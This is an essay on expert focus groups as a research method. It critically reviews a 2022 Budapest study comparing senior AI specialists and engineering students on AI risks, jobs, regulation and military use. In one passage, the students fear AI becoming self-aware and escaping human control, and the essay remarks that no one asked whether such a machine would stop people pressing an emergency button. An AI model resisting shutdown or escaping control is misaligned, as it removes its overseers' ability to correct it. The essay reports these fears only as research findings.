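# Expert focus groups as a way to learn what specialists think about AI risk and future trends

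## What an expert focus group is

An expert focus group is a moderated discussion among a few people chosen for their specialist knowledge. Researchers treat what the participants say to one another as data and analyse it as text, with little or no counting. The method is a form of elicitation, meaning any planned procedure for drawing out what people know, believe or expect. Researchers have used such groups to ask specialists what artificial intelligence (AI) is, where it will spread next and what dangers it brings.

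### How a session works

Focus groups are small, ideally four to eight people meeting for one to two hours, according to Kitzinger (1995) in *Qualitative Research*, an introduction to the method for medical researchers. Robinson (2019), in *Focus groups*, allows up to twelve people but prefers six to eight. With fewer than four, Robinson would consider a group interview instead, in which the researcher asks each person every question in turn. *Designing focus groups*, by Caillaud, Kalampalikis and Doumergue, recommends smaller groups the more participants care about the topic, because each will want to explain their view at length. Smaller groups therefore suit specialists discussing their own field.

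The moderator asks the questions and steers the discussion. The questions come from a discussion guide, an ordered list that the researchers write beforehand. Many guides start with general questions and move to specific ones. If researchers want to know whether specialists worry about AI-written propaganda, they can first ask about dangers in general and see whether anyone mentions it. After asking a question, a good moderator says little. Caillaud and colleagues borrow a comparison of the moderator to "the theatre manager rather than the director of the play", and warn that an unplanned question can make participants turn back to the moderator and stop talking to each other.

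Expert focus groups are distinctive because the participants talk to each other. When two people disagree in separate interviews, the researcher has to work out why afterwards, by what Kitzinger calls "armchair theorising". In a group, the moderator can ask them why they disagree.

Participants also raise matters that no researcher would have known to ask about. *Focus groups and prime ministers' chiefs of staff* (Rhodes and Tiernan, 2015) describes two groups with eleven people who had run the offices of Australian prime ministers. One participant recalled that a doctor travelling with the prime minister inspected the kitchen before a state dinner abroad, found a toilet in the middle of it and advised eating nothing. Another added the doctor's standing advice on lettuce and on brushing one's teeth. Protecting the prime minister's health was evidently part of a chief of staff's job, which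 the researchers had not known.

The presence of others can also keep people quiet. In a home for old people, Kitzinger saw that when anyone criticised the staff, other residents interrupted with cries of "you can't complain". Specialists depend less on their hosts than those residents did on the staff, but Robinson points to a milder pressure on almost anyone: agreeing is easier than arguing, so a group may look more united than its members are. Researchers can partly correct for this by giving each participant a short questionnaire or talking to them privately after the session.

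Researchers disagree about how much it matters that participants influence each other. Some take a view that Caillaud and colleagues call individualistic, in which each person has a real opinion and the group distorts it. Others treat the way a group arrives at a position as the finding. The choice depends on what one wants to learn. Mutual influence can be useful data in a study of how engineers argue about AI safety, but a researcher who wants eight separate expectations about the next ten years has good reason to treat it as a source of error.

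### From wartime radio to social science

The American sociologist Robert Merton traced the method to an evening in November 1941, when his colleague Paul Lazarsfeld took him to a radio studio. A dozen listeners there pressed a green button when they liked a broadcast and a red one when they did not, then explained their reactions to an experimenter. Merton found the questioning too directive, passed Lazarsfeld notes saying so, and soon had the chance to do it his own way. They used this "focused interview" during the war to develop instructional films and other programmes, and Merton published a book on it with two colleagues in 1956. Morgan (2021) traces the later history in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*. From about 1965 to 1985, the technique was used almost entirely in market research, where Lazarsfeld's students and co-workers had established it. When social scientists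 took it up again, they remembered so little of its origin that Morgan and a co-author presented it in 1984 as a new method that marketers had invented. Merton corrected them three years later. By 2020, more than 5,000 social science articles a year mentioned focus groups.

### When the participants are experts

Patients and customers in a focus group speak mainly from personal experience, while experts also provide information about their field. *The problem-centred expert interview* (Döringer, 2020) adopts a division of expert knowledge into three kinds from the sociologists Bogner and Menz. Technical knowledge covers the specifics of a field, such as how engineers train a model. Process knowledge comes from having been present, and includes who signs off a release and what happens when a test goes badly. Interpretative knowledge is the expert's own viewpoints and priorities, such as a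 conviction that job losses deserve more attention than rogue machines. An AI engineer can express all three in a single sentence, but they do not deserve equal trust, because a colleague can check the technical part, while the interpretative part is a well-informed opinion.

It can also be hard to tell who an expert is speaking for. An engineer at a ministry who predicts that AI will improve public services may be giving a personal guess or the ministry's official position. Döringer notes that researchers often can't tell which until they analyse the transcript.

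Specialist fields are small, so the participants may know one another and may have quarrelled. Rhodes and Tiernan brought together former political enemies, and learned only afterwards that one of them had not wanted to sit with a former colleague. That person took part because busy schedules had forced the researchers to hold two sessions. Junior researchers may also be reluctant to contradict the head of their laboratory. But acquaintance can help too, because, as Robinson observes, strangers cannot tell whether a speaker's story has any basis in fact. Rhodes and Tiernan make a related point about powerful people, who are practised at giving "strategic" answers. Such an answer may go unchallenged in an interview, but in a group, others who have done the same job can challenge it.

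Experts have reputations and employers to consider, and a focus group cannot offer them complete secrecy. Researchers can promise to withhold names, but they cannot guarantee that the other participants will keep what they hear private. The chiefs of staff had all left office and let the researchers quote them by name. Serving employees have less freedom. For *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár (2022) gathered eight senior AI experts on Zoom from Budapest. All eight declined to be named, several because they worked for the state and would have needed permission. In such cases, readers get unattributed statements, which name neither the speaker nor the employer. These give only partial protection, because re-identification, which means working out who an unnamed participant is from published details such as age, degree and type of employer,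 is a real possibility in a field where a few hundred people know each other.

### Live groups and groups that run for days

Busy specialists are hard to assemble. Rhodes and Tiernan spent several weeks trying to find a time that suited people in four Australian cities before they gave up on holding a single meeting. A live video group removes the travel, but everyone must still be free at the same time. It comes close to a meeting in person. Caillaud and colleagues report the same dynamics between participants, but caution that the technology and people's habits with it change too quickly for firm conclusions.

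Participants in a text group also don't have to take part at the same time. They write on a discussion board whenever they like, which gives them time to think. The discussion typically runs for a few days or weeks, according to YHEC's *Asynchronous online focus groups* (2025), though Graffigna and Bosio (2006) note that some projects last several months. *Using Social Media for Qualitative Health Research in Danish Women* describes a Facebook group that ran this way. Members could go back to an earlier question and add to their answers, but they had to look in several times a day to keep up and could easily miss a comment.

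*Avoiding Pitfalls and Realising Opportunities*, a review of recruitment for online groups, cites comparisons in which participants in the slower format gave more formal and considered replies but interacted less, and some dropped out. The slower format lets experts look up a figure before committing to it. But an answer written after a day's thought may be closer to a press statement than to what the same person would say in conversation.

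### Other ways of asking the same people

Individual interviews, surveys and Delphi studies are alternatives to the focus group. In an individual interview, one researcher talks with one expert. In a survey, researchers ask many people the same fixed questions. In a Delphi study, researchers send repeated questionnaires to a panel of experts, who see the panel's anonymous answers between rounds and may revise their own.

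| Method | Who sees whose answers | Do numbers result? | What the output looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert focus group | Everyone in the group, as people speak or write | Rarely | Themes, with passages of discussion |
| Individual interview | Only the researcher | Rarely | Separate accounts, which the researcher compares |
| Survey | Only the researcher, until publication | Yes | Percentages, averages and spreads |
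| Delphi study | The whole panel, without names, between rounds | Usually | Estimates or ratings after revision, often with reasons |

Focus groups and Delphi studies both let experts react to each other. In a Delphi study, experts read anonymous written answers, which they can move towards or ignore without embarrassment. Experts in a focus group respond directly to a person, perhaps a well-known one, who can answer back. They can also ask that person what they meant, which a questionnaire seldom allows.

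### From invitations to themes

Suppose a researcher wants to know what could go wrong when hospitals use AI to read X-rays. She uses purposive sampling, which means choosing participants for what they can contribute, because many people picked at random from the staff directory would never have seen such a system. To be invited as an expert, a person must meet her screening criteria, which are three years' work in health care or medical software and first-hand knowledge of at least one AI product. She invites two radiologists, a software engineer, a hospital lawyer and a safety inspector.

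The five talk for ninety minutes, and she then carries out a thematic analysis, in which she sorts what they said into recurring themes and interprets them. One radiologist said that colleagues no longer look twice at scans the software marks as clear, and the inspector had seen the same in another hospital. The lawyer asked who would be responsible for a missed tumour. She puts the first two remarks under "people stop checking" and the third under "liability". The first group produces nine themes, a second group of new people adds four, a third adds one and a fourth adds none. She stops there because she has reached saturation, the point at which further groups add few new themes.

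Saturation holds only for the kinds of people she invited. If none of the four groups included a nurse, her results will still be missing any problem that only nurses notice. If she had run only one group, she could not have judged saturation, because she would have had no other group to compare it with.

A list of themes can also hide how the group reached them. Caillaud and colleagues describe a study of ten French teams, with 65 members in total, who assess children's disabilities. In three of the teams the physician's view dominated, and colleagues who doubted it said so only indirectly, with remarks like "yes, but". An analyst who sorted those remarks only by topic could easily have recorded agreement. For this reason, Kitzinger recommends marking what happens in the conversation as well as its topics, including when someone defers to another speaker or changes their mind.

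### Range, frequency and accuracy

An expert focus group provides good evidence of what views exist among experts, but poor evidence of how common each view is. On its own, it provides hardly any evidence of whether those views are right.

One clear statement in a focus group shows that at least one qualified person is prepared to defend a view before colleagues. A view's absence from the discussion is much weaker evidence about the range of expert opinion. If one expert in ten held some view, a random draw of eight experts would include none of its holders 43 per cent of the time. A draw of 32, the equivalent of four such groups, would miss them about 3 per cent of the time. Purposive sampling can improve those odds if researchers seek out dissenters, but it can worsen them if everyone comes from the same circle. Dissenters who do take part may still not voice their disagreement.

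Measuring how common a view is among experts requires a different design. Suppose six of eight participants expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Even if the eight were a random sample and had answered independently, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all experts who agree would run from about 35 to 97 per cent. In a focus group, the researchers choose the participants, who then hear each other's answers, so the sample is not random and the answers are not independent. Kitzinger accordingly advises against using percentages in reports of focus groups. Merton held that his groups were sources of "new ideas and new hypotheses", and that only survey research could establish how widespread a reaction was. Morgan finds the demand for a follow-up survey old-fashioned because qualitative results can have value of their own, which is true, but a survey is still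 needed to establish how many people hold a view.

Checking the accuracy of what a focus group says requires evidence from outside the group. One of the Australian chiefs of staff recalled that the head of the prime minister's department had not been available to advise an incoming prime minister, but others contradicted her. Rhodes and Tiernan circulated the quotations to all the participants, interviewed other officials and compared the versions with other sources. They could do this because the events had already happened. When experts predict what AI will be like in ten years, there are no documents or witnesses to consult, and their agreement may mean only that they have read the same articles. Their predictions can be checked only later, and only if they are specific enough to be wrong. A forecast that software will read most chest X-rays without a radiologist by a stated year could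 be proved wrong, but "AI will transform medicine" is too vague to test. People seldom make specific forecasts in conversation unless the moderator presses them for a date and a number.

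## The online group of senior experts in Budapest, 2022

On the evening of 21 February 2022, Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár, two researchers from Óbuda University in Budapest, asked eight senior specialists on a Zoom call to picture the world in 2032. They did not ask for numbers. They later published their whole list of questions, so readers can see what prompted the answers. The conversation itself is much harder to reconstruct because nobody recorded it, although the Hungarian paper contains sixteen passages in quotation marks.

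The Budapest senior group was part of HEDY, a project that produced teaching materials about life with AI. The European Union's Erasmus+ education programme funded the project. According to Óbuda University's *Life in the AI Era (HEDY)*, the university led the consortium, and the work ran from November 2021 to October 2023. Partners in Spain, Portugal, Germany and Bulgaria planned their own groups, ideally one of experts and one of non-experts, with at least five people in each.

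The findings exist in several versions, which do not always match. The Hungarian paper is the fullest. Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár (2022) shortened it for English readers in *On the Road to Human-Scale Artificial Intelligence, as Seen by Our Experts*, which they translated with DeepL and Google Translate and had a human check. The English version omits the question list and the senior group's quotations. *HEDY*, a booklet by the project partners (Careglio, Alves Moreira and colleagues), includes most of the quotations in English but omits the group's views on job losses and military AI.

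### The nine planning steps

The procedure came from a marketing research textbook by Malhotra. Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár adapted it as follows:

1. Define the problem. They knew of many surveys, experiments and books about AI, but missed a recent Hungarian study in which well-informed specialists shared their views with each other.
2. Set the aims of the qualitative research. They wanted to map the present and future opportunities and risks of AI, and to compare senior experts with a second group, of engineering students.
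3. Choose the questions for each group.
4. Screen the participants. A market researcher would normally do this with a short questionnaire. Here it meant a checklist of credentials.
5. Write the discussion guide.
6. Hold the discussions.
7. Analyse the data, separately for each group.
8. Summarise the results, again separately.
9. Compare the two groups.

The plan is sensible and mostly concerns preparation. The credibility of the findings depends on step 7, but the paper covers that step in one sentence, which refers the reader to the results.

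One stated aim was to find out whether specialists see AI, on the whole, more as a risk or as an opportunity, but the guide doesn't include that question. The closest one is whether people in 2032 would be happier or more burdened with worries. The answer to that wouldn't settle the first question, since someone could expect the world to be safer and people to be more anxious.

### The session

The evening call lasted 125 minutes. Seven men and one woman took part, all graduates who had met the screening criteria. They were aged 28 to 61, with an average age of 43. They could see each other and the two moderators on their screens. The moderators were Heitlerné Lehoczky, a psychologist and economist, and Kollár, an engineer with a doctorate in economics who led the university's AI workshop. They also planned the study and interpreted the discussion. Kollár co-edited *HEDY* (2022), the special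 issue of Safety and Security Sciences Review in which the English version appeared.

The moderators let no observers in because they wanted everyone on the call to take an active part. That is a reasonable way to make guarded people comfortable, but an observer could have taken notes while the moderators listened, or told them afterwards if they had misheard something.

The participants asked not to be recorded. They had also declined to be named, and during the introductions they asked not to be identifiable. If the researchers had insisted on recording, some participants might have dropped out or the group might have spoken much less frankly.

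The guide has 23 entries, so eight people sharing 125 minutes would each have about 41 seconds per entry, even if the moderators never spoke. Moderators can skip questions, and some questions need only a word or two in reply. But a group that works through such a list in order will produce mostly short individual answers, with little time for the debate among participants that justifies holding a focus group.

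### The discussion guide

The guide has four stages.

| Stage | Entries | Subject | What the stage is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 2 | Who the participants are and what they work on | Getting everyone to speak, and a relaxed mood |
| Warm-up | 3 | When they first met AI, what attracted them, why they took it up | A relaxed mood, and some personal history |
| Main questions | 17 | Definitions, experience, dangers, the world in 2032, humane AI, their own fields | The substance of the study |
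| Closing | 1 | What they took from the discussion, in one sentence | A final statement from each person |

The Hungarian wording is informal throughout, with the familiar form of "you", which suits the friendly atmosphere the moderators wanted. In the warm-up, all the participants stressed how much science fiction had influenced them. They named Isaac Asimov, Stanisław Lem, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, among others, and one said that science and fantasy shape each other's development. No question mentioned fiction, so these comments are better evidence of its influence than answers to a question about films would have been.

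The discussion guide starts with questions about what AI means, how it differs from robots, and what experience participants have had with it. It then covers where AI will spread fast and what dangers and opportunities that brings. Threats to humanity come later, so participants could have raised them unprompted, but in the published account they hardly did. Apart from a remark about films in which robots enslave people, the dangers they named at that point came from people, namely AI serving a small group's desire for power and developers neglecting ethics. Comments about machines cleverer than people, and about whether humanity has a future, appear only among the closing statements, after the moderators had brought up dangers to humanity. If the written account follows the order of the conversation, the guide's questions may have prompted those comments.

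The moderators introduced the year 2032 by asking each participant to suppose that the same round table met again in ten years, and to say how different the world would be thanks to AI. The scene is easy to imagine, and the fixed year keeps one person from thinking five years ahead and another fifty. But the question presupposes that AI will make a difference, and "thanks to" sounds slightly favourable, in Hungarian as in English. Above all, nobody had to name an event or a probability, so two specialists could both have answered "very different" while one expected cures and the other expected wars. The moderators could have exposed the difference by asking, for example, what share of Hungarian factory jobs would be gone by 2032 and how sure each participant was.

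Some of the moderators' other questions also contain assumptions. They asked which problems AI will solve in the coming years, which leaves little room for the answer "few". They also described a growing demand that AI should develop only in directions that do not endanger humanity's development, then asked how this could be possible. A participant who thought the danger exaggerated would have had to dispute the premise before answering. A third question, whether participants can imagine a situation in which AI "does not think humanely", assumes that AI thinks.

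The moderators addressed some questions to the whole group and others to one person at a time. The difference is clear in Hungarian, which has separate singular and plural forms of "you", but not in English. "What does AI mean to you?" is in the plural and invites discussion. The request for a definition in one's own words and the question about 2032 are in the singular. Singular wording makes it harder for a confident speaker to answer for everyone, but it also encourages participants to take turns talking to the moderator instead of to each other.

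A guide also affects what a group leaves out. In *An essay on the life in the AI era*, a shorter booklet from the same project, Careglio, Alves Moreira and colleagues (2022) admit that the partners failed to ask any of their groups about AI's effect on the environment. They add that no participant raised it, and suggest that people may not see the environment as a major concern. That inference is weak, because people working through a long list of topics have little chance to start a new one, and the Budapest participants did name environmental protection as one of the areas where they had encountered AI.

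### Definitions, convenience and security

All eight participants offered a definition of AI. They and the moderators reworded the definitions several times but could not agree on one that captured the essence of them all. Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár do not print any of the eight, and their explanation of the disagreement is puzzling. They report that some participants put security ahead of convenience, while others thought that ordinary users would not use AI that is awkward or hard to understand, and that the money spent on developing it would not be recovered.

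This is a real disagreement about what AI products should be like, but two engineers could have it even if they defined AI in identical words. In the second part of the study, Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár say that the senior experts' definitions mainly listed technical features, which seems to be a different discussion. Without the definitions, a reader cannot tell whether the eight experts disagreed about the concept or just emphasised different things.

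The Hungarian word *biztonság* can be translated as either "safety", meaning protection from accidents, or "security", meaning protection from attackers, so one English text has a "comfort-safety axis" and the other has "security and convenience". The participants seem to have meant both, because the failures they discussed included cyberattacks as well as faulty training and programming.

The experts partly resolved the tension themselves by separating applications for amusement from professional ones. Ease of use mattered most to them in the first kind, but they could not imagine the second without proper protection of data and information. They were lenient about malfunctions that caused negligible damage and strict about those that caused serious damage. This principle is usable and fits their examples, which ranged from smart homes and personal assistants to military systems and China's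 social credit system.

The experts had less trouble distinguishing robots from AI. An assembly-line robot may make fixed movements using ordinary software without AI, and an AI that guards a computer network needs no body. The two fields overlap in machines such as social robots, which one participant said are what the average person imagines AI to be.

### Jobs and the world of 2032

The participants expected many occupations to disappear and new ones to appear that do not yet have names. Those with economics degrees explained that a company replaces workers once machines can do the job more cheaply and the investment pays for itself within an acceptable time. Companies had reasoned this way for decades, and car and electronics factories had already cut large numbers of jobs.

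The participants thought the clear losers would be older workers with little training who could not or would not learn another trade, and that the country's social insurance system would probably have to support them. They expected younger and better-educated people to see AI mainly as something new that would help their own development. The participants were also confident about their own futures and wanted to shape the changes rather than suffer them.

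The argument about payback is sound, but it isn't specific to factories, since a company can make the same calculation for translators, accountants or programmers. The only threat to graduates' jobs in the published account is one participant's remark that graduates would quickly lose their market value if they stopped training. Perhaps nobody raised any other threat, or perhaps someone did and it was left out of the notes.

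Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár divide the answers about 2032 into "subjective" and "objective" opinions. In their subjective opinions, the participants trusted that society and the economy would develop in a way that was good for the world overall. Their objective opinions were more pessimistic. They thought it very likely that interest groups would pay for AI that served only themselves. They expected cases in which a malfunctioning AI caused a far greater disaster than would have happened without it. They also expected something like an arms race, in which a country or company could intimidate its rivals merely by showing how advanced its AI was.

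Calling the second set objective overstates its authority, since both sets are opinions. The division seems to be between what participants hoped for and what they thought likely. This is still interesting, because a survey that asked only whether they were optimistic might have recorded eight optimists. It is unclear, though, whether all eight held both views or whether some were hopeful and others gloomy, which would change the meaning of the result considerably.

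When asked whether people would be happier or more worried, the group predicted a mixture of both. They thought many people would look for happiness in virtual worlds, where they or their avatars could be heroes, while much of the older generation would stay away. The participants were certain that these worlds would be popular but gave no figure for how popular.

### Rules, malicious developers and war

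The participants approved of international recommendations for ethical AI, which they described as based on Asimov's principles. In his stories, a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. The link to Asimov is doubtful as a description of actual policy. The recommendations of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, appear in Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár's own English version. They cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, robustness and accountability, and are addressed to governments and to the organisations that build and run AI, whereas Asimov's laws are commands to the robot. The participants who taught at universities said they took a more practical step by setting students only project topics that allow AI to be developed ethically.

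The group remained unconvinced that rules would be enough. One participant said that regulations are only as effective as people's obedience to them, and that "no punishment will deter those who develop AI with malicious intent", in Careglio and colleagues' translation. The participant was right that the most determined developers are the least likely to comply, but the quoted claim is too strong, since penalties deter some people who mean harm, as the participant also acknowledged.

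A second participant objected that technical people underestimate the public, who can change the direction AI is taking if enough of them dislike it and say so. A third answered that this works only if everyone has a realistic and fairly thorough knowledge of AI. The paper rarely shows participants responding to one another like this. The English booklet includes only the first speaker's pessimistic view and leaves out both replies.

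Asked about inhumane AI, the group turned to national security and defence, where they found it acceptable for AI to break Asimov's laws partly or entirely, under certain conditions. A counterstrike should not be glaringly larger than the original strike. People must have a chance to intervene and settle the matter peacefully before the AI does serious damage. Neither side should aim to annihilate the other, and both should keep to international law. The English version calls this "artificial humanity".

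The condition about intervention would be the hardest to meet. Much of the military appeal of AI is that it reacts faster than people can, and a weapon that waits for approval loses some of that advantage. The account does not show whether anyone pointed this out, or whether all eight participants accepted the exception or only those who worked in security. At least one participant accepted it. The group met three days before Russia began its full-scale invasion of neighbouring Ukraine, so the war cannot have influenced these answers.

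### Eight closing statements

At the end, the moderators asked each participant to sum up the evening's lesson in one sentence. The paper prints eight replies, all longer than a sentence. There were also eight participants, so this is the only place where a reader can count views with some confidence.

Only one reply mentions AI becoming cleverer than people. Its author treats this as certain and says of such an entity, "We have to work to make it see us as a friend". Another says that humanity's future depends on whether professionals speak up loudly enough when AI development turns harmful. A third says it is up to people whether humanity wins or loses by AI, and a fourth would prefer cooperation to a contest of AI against AI. One urges people to get to know AI before they decide to love or hate it, and another asks specialists to find a realistic scenario between utopia and dystopia and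 explain it clearly. One participant hopes that no sane professional would want to turn AI against us. The last says only that such conversations are useful.

The eight replies give a fair idea of how differently people can sum up the same two-hour session. They do not show that seven of the eight thought superhuman AI unlikely, since someone limited to one sentence may well choose to mention something else.

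### Quotations without a recording

None of the versions explains how the quotations were produced, including who took notes, whether one moderator wrote while the other spoke, or how soon afterwards they wrote up the session. The longest quotation is fifty Hungarian words, in complete, well-formed sentences with no hesitations. A fast typist could have captured it, or participants could have typed their closing statements into Zoom's chat, but no version mentions either. The safest reading is that the quotations are reconstructions that probably convey what the speakers meant but may not give their exact words.

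Rutakumwa, Mugisha and colleagues (2019) measured how much such reconstructions lose in *Conducting in-depth interviews with and without voice recorders*, which compared 60 interviews from a study of older people with HIV in Uganda. Two interviewers, each with more than twenty years' experience, recorded the conversations but also wrote them up from notes and memory without listening to the recordings, preferably on the same day. Their accounts were on average half as long as the transcripts and covered the main themes about equally well, but some details were wrong. One man said he would rate his quality of life at 90 per cent if not for an injury, but the written account gave the figure as 100 per cent.

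This suggests that the Budapest paper is reliable on broad themes. If it says that the group discussed job losses and malicious developers, the group almost certainly did. But the Ugandan interviewers had to remember only one person's remarks at a time, and their written accounts grouped those remarks by topic instead of keeping them in order. The order matters little in an interview, but in a group it shows who changed whose mind.

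Hill, Tawiah-Agyemang and colleagues (2022), in *Are verbatim transcripts necessary in applied qualitative research*, tried using notes instead of transcripts for interviews and focus groups during two large health trials in Ghana. With training and daily feedback, the interview notes worked well, although interviewers tended to tidy up people's language. One wrote "high blood pressure" where the respondent had said that her "blood was up". The method failed with focus groups because the interviewers wrote down each group's consensus but not the discussion that led to it. The researchers learned little from these notes, so they recorded and transcribed later groups, which were much more informative.

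The Budapest paper has this weakness. Many of its sentences begin with what "our experts" think, and one participant visibly answers another only in the exchange about public pressure. The student group two days later allowed a recording, and the account of that session includes more disagreement, such as three distinct opinions on whether technology can replace human touch. The students may simply have argued more because they already knew each other and sat in one room, but the difference is what one would expect from the Ghanaian experience.

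The reliance on notes also weakens one of the study's main comparisons. Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár conclude that the students spoke more emotionally and the senior experts more factually and rationally. Notes leave out laughter, hesitation and strong language, so part of that contrast could come from how the sessions were recorded.

Going without a recorder can be the right choice. Rutakumwa and colleagues defend it for people whose trust a recorder would destroy, such as women who sell sex in a country where that is illegal. Hungarian state employees have less to fear, but they too could get into trouble for what they say. Researchers who don't record should explain why to their readers. *Participants’ perspectives of weekly telephonic mood monitoring in South Africa*, a study that also relied on notes from unrecorded interviews, lists the missing recordings as a limitation that affects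 the accuracy of its quotations. The Budapest papers mention the missing recording only in a table. The researchers could have made up for much of the loss with little effort by having each moderator write a separate account that night and sending the quotations to the participants for correction. The papers don't report whether they did either.

Translation changed some of the wording further. In the Hungarian paper, the view that society is unprepared for AI is a paraphrase of what the experts thought. The booklet by Careglio and colleagues presents it as a direct quotation from one expert: "Society is fundamentally unprepared for the rapid changes brought about by AI". More seriously, the participant who hoped that no professional would turn AI against humanity had asked a rhetorical question, which the booklet turns into a statement that such a professional "might have an interest in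 tuning it against us". This is close to the opposite of the original meaning.

### From notes to conclusions

The analysis is as hard to follow as the note-taking. Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár cite textbooks, including Krippendorff's on content analysis, and say they aimed for a description that keeps the essence of what people said and places it in context. Content analysis in Krippendorff's sense needs written rules for sorting text into categories, so that a second person can apply them and compare results. The two researchers give no categories or rules in either the Hungarian or the English version, and they don't say whether they sorted the material independently. Nobody else can repeat the analysis, because there is no recording and there are no published notes.

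The authors also rarely say how many participants held a view. They note when all eight did something, such as offering a definition, and occasionally attribute a remark to one of them. But they attribute most views to "our experts", which could mean all eight or just the two who talked most. They credit the argument about replacing workers to "both" participants with economics degrees, though their list of qualifications includes three. Even without percentages, words such as "one", "several" and "nobody objected" would have helped readers judge how widely each view was shared.

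The paper's conclusions also include claims that don't appear in its results. The participants spoke of vanishing occupations and older workers left behind, but the conclusions attribute to them a warning of mass unemployment that could grow into a crisis for the whole of society. The final comparison lists algorithmic bias and discrimination, with religion and gender identity as examples, among the risks the focus groups described. Neither group's results report anyone raising the subject. It first appears in the authors' own discussion of the senior group, next to a reference to a book chapter on AI. A reader who wanted to know whether these specialists had thought of algorithmic bias would therefore be misled.

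The authors' opinions enter the results in other ways. They interrupt their account of the ethics discussion to say that they fully approve of the participants' attitude. The strongest agreement they report is that specialists should stop debating whether AI is useful and start preparing society for it, with clear and up-to-date teaching materials. The participants may well have been as emphatic about this as the paper suggests, but HEDY existed to produce such materials, so this finding especially needs checking against a recording.

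Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár argue that because most of the group had known AI since its early theoretical models, their opinion on future trends is authoritative. Long experience helps people explain how a technology developed and recognise when an old promise is being repeated, but it is not evidence that they can forecast well. That would require comparing their earlier forecasts with what happened, and the study collected no past predictions.

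## Groups compared with students and non-experts

When eight specialists predict that AI will destroy jobs, they may be drawing little on their expertise, because many people who know nothing about AI predict the same. To help separate what specialists know from what everybody has heard, researchers put similar questions to a group of non-experts and look for points that only the specialists raise. A point that both groups raise may still be true, but people can evidently think of it without specialist knowledge.

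The comparison shows the effect of expertise only if the groups differ in little else. If retired engineers talk more about privacy than schoolchildren do, the cause could be their training, their age or the decades they spent without smartphones. When groups differ in several ways at once, researchers can't tell which difference produced the result, a problem statisticians call confounding.

In HEDY, the European project behind the Budapest groups, each of the five national partners covered its own topic. According to the head counts in the longer project booklet by Careglio and colleagues, 39 experts and 42 other people took part. Four of the five comparison groups consisted of students or recent graduates, and the fifth, in Barcelona, consisted of people who already had degrees. None of the five included older workers with little training, whom the Budapest senior group expected to lose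 most from AI.

### The Budapest students

On 23 February 2022, two days after the seniors' Zoom call, Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár met five students in person at Óbuda University. The researchers had emailed everyone enrolled in Kollár's spring course on AI in engineering, and these five volunteered. The group consisted of three women and two men, aged 20 to 28. They talked for 135 minutes and allowed an audio recording.

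Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár call the five students "junior experts". All five were taking a bachelor's degree in security engineering and specialising in information security, and some had earlier training as network administrators or machine programmers. They knew more about computers than most people, but it was still February, so they had probably attended no more than a few classes of the AI course. Careglio and colleagues call the same five people "non-AI experts", and say that they met on Zoom and were master's students. The journal articles are probably right about the place and the degree, since they give the room number and the seating plan. It is harder to settle which label is right, and this affects whether the study compares levels of experience within a field or experts with non-experts.

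Like the seniors, the students ranked job loss first among the dangers, thought that people who didn't prepare in time would lose out, and feared that politicians would use AI for their own ends. Both groups wanted an independent board of scientists to set the direction of development. Neither group agreed on a definition of AI. Four of the students' definitions are published, but none of the seniors' are. One student called AI a mirror image of its creator. Another reasoned that anything that can learn can change, so AI may not remain what its makers created, which is also why AI safety researchers worry about systems that learn.

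The students were more afraid than the seniors. When asked about dangers in general, they said that AI might become increasingly independent, become self-aware and escape human control. The published account of the senior group mentions a machine cleverer than people only in one closing statement. The students wanted an emergency stop button for this danger, as well as for malfunctions and cyberattacks, but nobody in the published account asked whether a self-aware machine would stop people from pressing it.

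They thought harder about control when discussing self-driving cars. They argued that a car that cannot decide what to do should not suddenly hand control to a passenger who may be asleep, because people react more slowly than the machine and would almost certainly do the wrong thing. They still wanted people to be able to take over whenever it was safe. This position is more careful than wanting a stop button for everything, since it takes into account that human control can cause accidents.

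The students were also cautious users. Some had tried an app that solves mathematics problems and had often caught it making mistakes. They accepted its answer if it matched their own, and otherwise kept their own. One said that machine intelligence should be believed only when it gave the same result as human intelligence. Users who follow this rule won't adopt the app's errors, but they won't catch their own either unless a mismatch makes them check their work.

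The students often returned to differences between generations. The senior group's account hardly covers this subject, apart from remarks about older workers and older people avoiding virtual worlds. The students thought people of their parents' age, roughly 45 to 60, understand AI least and fear for their jobs, partly because they get their ideas from films and tabloids. They described most people their own age as uninterested or resigned. They themselves accepted that apps monitor them constantly because, as one put it, there was nothing they could do. They said small children grow up with AI and take it for granted.

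These reports are second-hand. The senior group, whose members were up to 61 years old, probably included several people of the parents' age who had worked with AI for years. That doesn't refute the students, who were talking about the general public, but being older doesn't necessarily mean knowing little about AI.

The students admitted more openly that they didn't know what the world would be like in 2032. One said AI research might be where it was in 2022, or everyone might be travelling in self-driving cars. Another summed up the session by saying they had only guesses. This is more honest than making confident predictions, but a range from no progress to self-driving cars for everyone is so wide that almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

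### Too many differences at once

Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár attribute the contrast mainly to age and experience. They suggest that the students found AI films more threatening because AI will be a bigger part of their future lives, and that the seniors could speak factually because they had concrete experience to share. Both explanations are plausible, but the groups also differed in many other ways.

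| | Senior group | Student group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 28 to 61, average 43 | 20 to 28, average 24 |
| Position | Established specialists | Bachelor's students |
| Women and men | 1 and 7 | 3 and 2 |
| Setting | Zoom, Monday evening | Around a table, Wednesday morning |
| Time available per person | About 16 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Audio recording | No | Yes |
| Names in the paper | Withheld | Printed in full |
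| Relation to Kollár | Fellow specialists | Students on Kollár's course |
| Warm-up questions | How they came to work on AI | Childhood toys, films and the feelings these aroused |

The last row alone casts doubt on the finding about fear. Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár state that the method was identical for both groups, and the main questions do cover the same topics. But the moderators opened the student session by asking about robot toys and AI films, and then about what the students had felt and thought during the films and why. The students named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina*, among many others. They agreed that films usually show AI in a bad light, and most of them went on to describe a gloomy future. After that discussion, a comment about machines breaking loose was to be expected. The seniors also brought up films, but in answer to a question about how they had first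 come across AI, and nobody had asked them what they felt.

The recording of the students probably preserved emotion that the notes on the seniors lost. Each student also had more time, and the students already knew one another, which the researchers said helped the conversation start easily.

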